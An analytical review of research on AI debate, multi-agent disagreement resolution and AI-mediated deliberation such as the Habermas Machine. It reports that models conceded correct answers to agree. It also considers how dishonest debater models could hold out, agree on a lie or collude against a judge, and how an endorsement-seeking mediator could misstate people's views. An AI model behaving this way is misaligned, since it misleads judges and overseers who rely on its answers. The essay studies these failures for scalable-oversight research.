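Judging from the published figures, about 40% of exchanges between GPT-4o and Claude ended in agreement on the wrong answer, as did about 30% of those between GLM and Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer to 56 of 88 questions. After the exchanges, the judge was right on only 34, so GPT-4o must have talked Claude out of at least 20 or so right answers.

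The rates at which the models changed their answers help explain this. The table shows how often each model switched to the other's answer in a given round.

| Model | Switched when its answer was wrong | Switched when its answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o cooperated in that it was willing to concede, but it gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its concessions were almost no guide to who was right. Kimi was much better at telling when to concede, which probably explains why its pair gained from the exchange.

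The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75% and scored it with the Brier score, where lower is better. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored 0.068 when it switched to a right answer and 0.549 when it switched to a wrong one, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time it switched. Telling one of the models to seek agreement, or to resist it, changed accuracy on GPQA by about one percentage point at most.

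Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied the same problem, which they called sycophancy, or excessive agreement. On common-sense questions, they measured how often models abandoned right answers during a disagreement and had another model score how much the debaters echoed each other. The two measures were closely correlated (*r* = 0.90). They also gave debaters personalities ranging from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker". Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly, and the best results often came from mixing the two types, although the gains were small. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) links the tendency to training that rewards models for being helpful and inadvertently penalises dissent, and distinguishes this kind of conformity from other ways in which reading a peer's answer can worsen a model's reasoning.

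Models can cooperate without having to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of instructions for pairs of models looking for mistakes in GPT-4's work. Competitive debaters tried to win, and consensus-seeking debaters revised their answers towards agreement. Collaborative debaters added missing evidence, admitted the other side's correct points and pointed out possible flaws in their own claims. A judge then read their whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement.

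Debates were scored with F2, which penalises missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms. Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, collaborative debate, which kept disagreement visible, scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking. When the models started with different answers, the outcome of consensus-seeking depended little on which model was right, and strong models dropped correct judgements to match weaker partners.

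Chen, Niu and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition. In a competitive debate, the judge may ignore everything the debaters say. The debaters then have no reason to be informative, so the judge is right to ignore them and the debate is useless. Competition alone therefore guarantees no benefit. But the proof compares this worst outcome of competition with the best outcome of collaboration, and it defines collaborative debaters as ones that want to inform the judge, without showing how to ensure that they do.

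### Why debate makes the debaters opponents

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that both methods are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. They did not test this claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Under disagreement resolution, a dishonest model paired with an honest one can refuse to concede and wait for its partner to reconsider, as GPT-4o did in most rounds. Once they agree, the judge hears no objection, but in a debate the honest model has to keep objecting. Two dishonest models told to resolve their disagreement can agree on a lie at once, whereas debaters competing for the judge's verdict each gain by exposing the other. Debaters could still collude, but they would give up a chance to win.

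Supporters of debate do not assume that the debaters will cooperate, because the method is meant for systems that nobody can yet trust to do so. Debate is also a way to train systems, by rewarding whichever side wins. Elasky and colleagues describe a proposed safety argument in which this training helps to produce honest systems, provided that the judge's verdicts are a trustworthy reward and several other assumptions hold. Disagreement resolution has no obvious equivalent training method. Rewarding models for agreeing would teach them to agree whether or not their conclusion is true. Rewarding them only for agreeing on the truth would require an answer key, which is missing in the cases that scalable oversight is for. Jiang and colleagues tested only instructions and left training to later work.

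This defence works only if the judge can follow the debate. The judge here was right 49.2% of the time, and a judge with that accuracy would reward dishonest debaters about as often as honest ones. With a judge that weak, neither method offers much protection against dishonest models, though debate at least records the objection so that a better judge could find it.

Elasky and colleagues' debates on code and puzzles fall between the two methods, because the critic could agree with the proposer but could not change sides afterwards. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they did without a critic, and rejected right ones about as often. A critic that commits early can still agree when agreement is warranted, and several rounds of confident argument cannot make it switch sides. Jiang and colleagues' models also began with independent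 answers, but the judge's prompt contained only their final positions and the reasoning behind them. It would be easy to test the effect of also showing the judge which answer each model started with and what made one of them switch.

### Cruxes about values

Every question in these experiments had an answer key, and a crux was something like whether a sum had to use all four numbers. A question such as whether a school should require uniforms also raises other kinds of crux. Suppose two AI systems disagree about uniforms and list the points their disagreement depends on.

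| Crux | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much do uniforms reduce bullying over clothes? | Factual | A trial across many schools |
| Do uniforms cost poor families more than ordinary clothes? | Factual | A survey of what families spend |
| How large a fall in bullying would justify telling students what to wear? | Evaluative | No measurement |
| Is a cost to poor families worse than the same cost to rich ones? | Evaluative | No measurement |

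The factual and evaluative cruxes interact. Cost aside, suppose one system would support uniforms if they reduced bullying by at least 5%, and the other only if they reduced it by at least 40%. If a trial finds a fall of 50%, both will support uniforms, and if it finds 2%, both will oppose them. If it finds 20%, they will accept the same figure and still disagree. Evidence about bullying can therefore resolve the dispute only if the result falls outside the gap between their thresholds. For someone who thinks a school has no right to choose students' clothes, no figure would be high enough, so bullying is not a crux.

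Some cruxes that seem to be about values depend on factual questions. An opponent of school uniforms may object because they think choosing clothes matters to teenagers' happiness, which researchers could investigate. A simple test is to ask whether the opponent would still object if students turned out not to mind. If so, the objection is probably about freedom itself.

CFAR says Double Crux requires, among other things, confidence in objective truth. In its view, even the question of whether orange is a better colour than green has a definite answer, however hard to find. A moral realist could accept something similar about the threshold for uniforms, but a relativist would not expect a single right threshold.

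Two AI systems told to resolve the dispute might still agree on a threshold of, say, 15%, but their agreement would be poor evidence that 15% was right. They might have learned similar values in training, or one might have given way as readily as GPT-4o did. They might also choose whatever they expected the judge to like, since the models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* often preferred the side that suited the judge described to them. If the judge accepted the agreement, the systems would have made a political decision for the judge, who might not have noticed that there was one to make.

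It would be safer to tell the debaters to resolve only the factual cruxes and leave the evaluative ones to the judge. They might report that uniforms would probably reduce bullying by about 20% at little extra cost, and that the decision depends on whether that reduction is worth the loss of choice. The judge would still have to answer that question honestly. A committed opponent of uniforms who had always said a 10% reduction would be enough could demand 30% after hearing the figure. Judges could guard against this by stating what result would change their minds before they see the evidence, as adversarial collaborators do.

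## AI mediation between citizens who disagree

Even when AI debaters have settled the facts, someone still has to decide how much each consideration should count. In AI mediation, the people who disagree decide this themselves. An AI system may draft a statement for them to accept, suggest more considerate wording or keep their discussion moving, but it doesn't argue for a side, and nobody gives a verdict. Most experiments on mediation therefore measure whether people endorse a statement or feel understood, and rarely measure whether their views become more accurate.

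### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Group members never spoke to each other. Instead, the system took each person's views privately and then proposed something they might all accept.

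A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion, 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft. The system repeats this process to produce several statements.
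5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose five people consider three statements about the voting age.

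| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 for all elections | 16 for local elections only | No change |
| 2 | 16 for local elections only | 16 for all elections | No change |
| 1 | No change | 16 for local elections only | 16 for all elections |

The local-only statement beats the all-elections statement by 3 to 2 and the no-change statement by 4 to 1, so it wins. If each person could name only a first choice, the local-only statement would tie with the all-elections statement. The method often selects compromises like this, and it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

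### What happened in the groups

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

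The critiques helped. In three other sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they read last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques, and participants ranked those lower.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side, so a 4 to 1 split scored 60 and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch every five rounds. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous rounds rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

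Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not become less divided. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

Participants' reports suggest that some of the agreement came from wording. In 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed. Yet in 66.6%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. So in at least a quarter of all rounds, a participant whose view had not changed still preferred the group statement to their own. The system may have put their position better than they could, or the statement may have been broad enough for people with different positions to recognise their own in it.

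### Minorities and a citizens' assembly

A system that seeks endorsement could please the majority and ignore everyone else. To check this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% in the revised statements, probably because people in the minority used their critiques to object.

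Opinions still tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further towards it, so exposure to the majority's position does not seem to explain the shift.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly in 2023, in which a representative sample of 200 people from the UK met for three one-hour sessions. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

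| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change, and the rise in opposition to free childcare from birth, from 33% to 41%, was not statistically significant. Support grew for both asylum and national pride, so a simple left-wing or right-wing slant in the system is a less likely explanation. But everyone in the sample took part, so there was no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without mediation. Unlike real citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts, so the shifts must have come from what participants already knew and what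 the system wrote.

### Agreement without argument

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who write to a machine in isolation are not deliberating. He thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. A group might therefore have found wording everyone could accept without resolving the underlying conflict. He also worries that people who see an AI system as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

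In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández criticises the machine for treating agreement as a required outcome. Its participants cannot defend their opinions or question anyone else's, and a group cannot conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. He argues that this misreads Habermas, who held that people deliberating must be open to agreement but need not reach it. The philosopher Alessandro Volpe makes a similar point, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

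The objection about irreconcilable positions applies more to what the system is meant to do than to what it can do. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that designers could prompt the system for areas of disagreement instead of a consensus statement. The system would then need a different measure of success, because it currently selects the statements that people are most likely to endorse.

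Palomo Hernández's criticism of how the questions were chosen is stronger. An AI system generated them from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any that were likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results may not apply to the subjects people are angriest about. In real politics, choosing the question is also a way of exercising power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* extends this criticism to small citizen panels in general, arguing that they appeal to the implausible idea that democracy can do without power relations.

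In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the machine's developers accept that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They say researchers still have to find out whether a good proposal needs either. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This partly answers Sætra, but the participants were describing their experience of the process, not their opinion of their opponents.

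The follow-up paper also defines "common ground" modestly, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

### Exaggeration and refusal to compromise

The Habermas Machine works as intended only if people write what they think. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the predicted vote contributed more than any other part of the system to producing popular statements, and it depends on the opinions people write.

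In the voting-age example, suppose the two people who want 16-year-olds to vote in all elections pretend to prefer no change to a local-only reform. If the system believes them, "no change" beats "local-only" by 3 to 2, "local-only" beats "all elections" by 3 to 2, and "all elections" beats "no change" by 4 to 1. Every statement loses to one of the others, and the Schulze method leaves "all elections" and "local-only" tied. Exaggerating has given the two an even chance of winning, when they would otherwise have lost. But they would have to guess the others' views correctly, because the same trick could help the no-change side in a group that was divided differently.

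Rankings at least limit the effect of exaggeration, since the most anyone can do against a statement is rank it last. A 2022 predecessor of the system combined predictions of how strongly each person would agree with a statement, so an overstated opinion might have counted for more. Palomo Hernández criticises the system's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises total satisfaction, but this fits the 2022 version better than the 2024 one.

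Nobody can block a statement by refusing to compromise, because the rule doesn't require unanimity. But since minorities gained weight after the critiques, a participant who keeps objecting may move the statement further toward their own view than one who accepts a reasonable draft. The experiments could not show how often people would try this, because the statements changed no law and participants had little to gain from holding out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and call for tests in which people deliberately try to manipulate the system.

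Mediation therefore needs a different kind of cooperation from debate. Participants have to report their opinions honestly, but unlike a debate judge, they do not have to be willing to give up a favoured answer. Honesty may be harder to secure in mediation, because nobody in the Habermas Machine sees or questions another person's opinion, whereas AI debaters face an opponent who can expose a false claim.

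### Rewording messages about guns

An AI system can also help opponents talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online conversation. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 intercepted some of one partner's messages before they were sent and suggested three rewordings. One restated the other person's main point to show understanding, one acknowledged that it was legitimate to hold a different view, and one was more polite. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

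| Outcome | Effect of the AI suggestions |
|---|---|
| Tone of the reworded messages | More positive, with more agreement and acknowledgement |
| Whether the other partner felt understood and respected | Up 4 percentage points |
| The other partner's willingness to let opponents express their views | Up 2.5 points, and about 6 in the longest conversations |
| Whether the assisted writer felt understood and respected | No clear change |
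| The assisted writer's willingness to let opponents express their views | Up by a similar amount to the partner's |
| Either person's views on gun policy | No more change than in unassisted conversations |

Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the planned length, so the six-point figure comes from the more persistent pairs.

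As Argyle and colleagues had predicted, policy views did not change. This reassured them because it suggested that the AI had improved the conversations without manipulating anyone. But it also means the experiment gives no sign that politer conversations brought people closer to the truth about gun laws. A politer opponent might still avoid the backlash that vitriolic arguments caused in *Confronting Core Issues*.

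This kind of help requires very little goodwill. Nobody has to compromise, and a hostile user can ignore the suggestions. But an insincere user can also accept them all. People normally take courtesy as a sign of respect, and it is a weaker sign when software supplies it. If people knew their opponents had such help, they might feel less understood than the participants did.

### Deliberative polls

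Unlike the Habermas Machine, a deliberative poll gives people information and a chance to question each other. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give its members balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question a panel. They then repeat the survey. The results are meant to show what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

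In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues describe a 2021 American poll on climate and energy. In 104 groups, 962 people discussed the issue by video, while a separate sample of 661 only answered the questionnaires. An automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds, encouraged quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. It did not summarise opinions or propose compromises, so the participants did the reasoning themselves.

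Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On the 27 questions where the parties were furthest apart, answers to 22 changed significantly compared with the sample that did not deliberate. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to at least 55% on many issues, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas, so people were not simply agreeing with whatever seemed expected.

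The parties moved closer together, whereas supporters and opponents in Guess and Coppock's experiments mostly moved in parallel. The scale may explain some of this difference, because people who already strongly supported climate action had little room to move further up it. Earlier face-to-face polls had also narrowed party differences. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that people try harder to be accurate when they think their views will matter and know they will have to explain them. If so, a well-designed discussion could make people more cooperative, so organisers would not have to find participants who already were.

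Participants also became more likely to agree with four factual statements about climate change, and the increase was largest among those who started with the most conservative views on climate policy. People whose beliefs or worries about the climate grew stronger also tended to become more supportive of climate policies. This correlation does not prove that learning facts changed anyone's mind about policy. The four statements measured how far people saw climate change as a problem rather than what they had learned.

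The study compared the whole package of briefing, discussion and panels with no deliberation. A third sample that read the briefing materials but never met would show whether the discussion added anything beyond the reading. People willing to spend a weekend discussing energy policy may also be more open-minded than average, though they came from the same survey panel as the comparison sample.

The effects of deliberation seem to have lasted longer than those of GPT-3's rewordings. A year later, among people who called climate the most important issue, those who had deliberated were about 10% more likely to want a Democratic Congress. The researchers take this as a sign that participants had begun to connect their votes with their views on policy.

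### AI moderators and advocates

More than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, and AI could make them cheaper to run. It is less certain whether AI improves the discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested two kinds of AI facilitator in live groups of three that had to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with either kind and 4.5 without a facilitator. People also felt about equally heard (4.4 with a facilitator, 4.5 without). Dividing charity money is a friendly task, and a facilitator might help more in a group that was struggling.

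AI can add arguments that a group has missed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two experiments with a bot that followed a chatroom discussion, identified missing arguments and introduced them. The bot significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference. Such a bot could help with one weakness of the Habermas Machine, which works only with the reasons its participants supply. But a wider range may include bad arguments, and the group still has to tell the good arguments from the bad.

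Other designs reduce what people have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion takes more attention than most people can give. This would let many more people take part, but they would not hear the arguments themselves. An agent might also soften its user's position to reach an agreement, just as GPT-4o gave up correct answers when Jiang and colleagues told models to resolve their disagreements.

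*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a news report that Washington, D.C. is using an online platform to involve residents in making AI policy. A government pilot will be a harder test than the British experiments, because residents will have a reason to exaggerate if their answers can affect the rules.

AI debate could fit into such a process at the stage where a citizens' assembly normally hears from experts. Two AI advocates would present opposing cases on the voting age, question each other's evidence and answer the members' questions. The members would then discuss the issue among themselves, with or without a mediator. *OmouAI* (2026) comes close to this design. In its system, simulated people with different outlooks argue about a policy with a human user. The system combines language models with formal methods for representing how arguments support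 and attack each other.

The advocates would not need goodwill, since each would gain by exposing the other's errors, but the panel members would need some, because they could ignore the side they disliked, as the readers in *Argumentative Experience* largely did. Unlike those readers, citizens on a panel would have to explain their conclusions to one another, which might make them listen more carefully if Fishkin and colleagues are right about motivation. A trial could test this by giving the same AI debate to panels that discuss it and to individuals who only vote.

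Debate might also be useful for checking the mediator. Tessler, Evans and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then combine these into ten statements and then into one. Nobody could read everything to check that the final statement was faithful, and a mediator optimized only for endorsement might produce something bland or attribute to people opinions they never expressed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest AI critiques or debates as possible safeguards. Debate would suit this task even if the residents were arguing about values, because whether a statement reflects what they wrote is mostly a factual question. The debaters could quote the residents, and a program could verify the quotes, as in Khan and colleagues' debates.

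### Consensus compared with truth

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine's task as finding common ground among people who are already informed. If four of a group's five members wrongly believed that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, the group's statement might repeat the mistake. Those four would probably endorse the statement, and if the fifth member gave in, the group's agreement score would rise.

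Agreement can be evidence of truth when people reach it separately. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, neither answer is more likely at the outset, and each of five people is independently right 60% of the time. If all five give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%.

If they split 3 to 2, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Suppose the two dissenters then read a statement that favours the majority's answer and adopt it without learning anything else. The group is now unanimous, but the probability that it is right is still 60%. Someone who saw only the final vote could easily mistake this for the 88% case.

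The dissenters may have had a better reason to change their minds. If one member knows that 16-year-olds can vote in Austria and the system includes this in its statement, the others learn something relevant, and their agreement deserves more trust. The published results don't show whether the dissenters learned something like this or deferred, because they record how many people changed sides but not which facts or reasons persuaded them.

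Other measures of success have the same limitation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is a randomised experiment in which some people reflect on a policy with an AI system before discussing it in a group. Its main outcome is the quality of the discussion. Good discussion probably helps people find mistakes, but a group can exchange reasons respectfully and still be wrong.

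*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a partial substitute for an answer key. It has people discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models and compares their changes of opinion with those of participants in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. A model that pushes people in a different direction would deserve scrutiny, particularly since AI systems can be persuasive about politics. But this standard depends on the quality of the polls. If a poll's briefing left out an important fact, a model that supplied it might shift opinion in a better direction and receive a worse score.

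Researchers could test directly whether mediation makes people more accurate by giving the Habermas Machine factual claims like those in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, with groups drawn from both camps. They could measure the accuracy of members' answers before and after mediation and compare it with the results of a debate. They could also ask one participant to include a false claim in an opinion, then count how often the claim reached the group's statement and how often a critique removed it. Mediation might do well when somebody in the group knew the answer and badly when most members shared a misconception.

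No such test exists for the part of a dispute that depends on values. A constructivist might give moral weight to what people would accept under fair conditions, but five strangers writing to an AI system for 15 minutes fall far short of those conditions. Their agreement can still be useful without being evidence of moral truth. If people who disagree about the voting age all accept a trial in local elections, a council has a policy it can defend to both sides, and the trial may produce evidence about how 16-year-olds vote. Some people may accept the trial because they think it is right, and others because they expect to lose a vote on any option they prefer.
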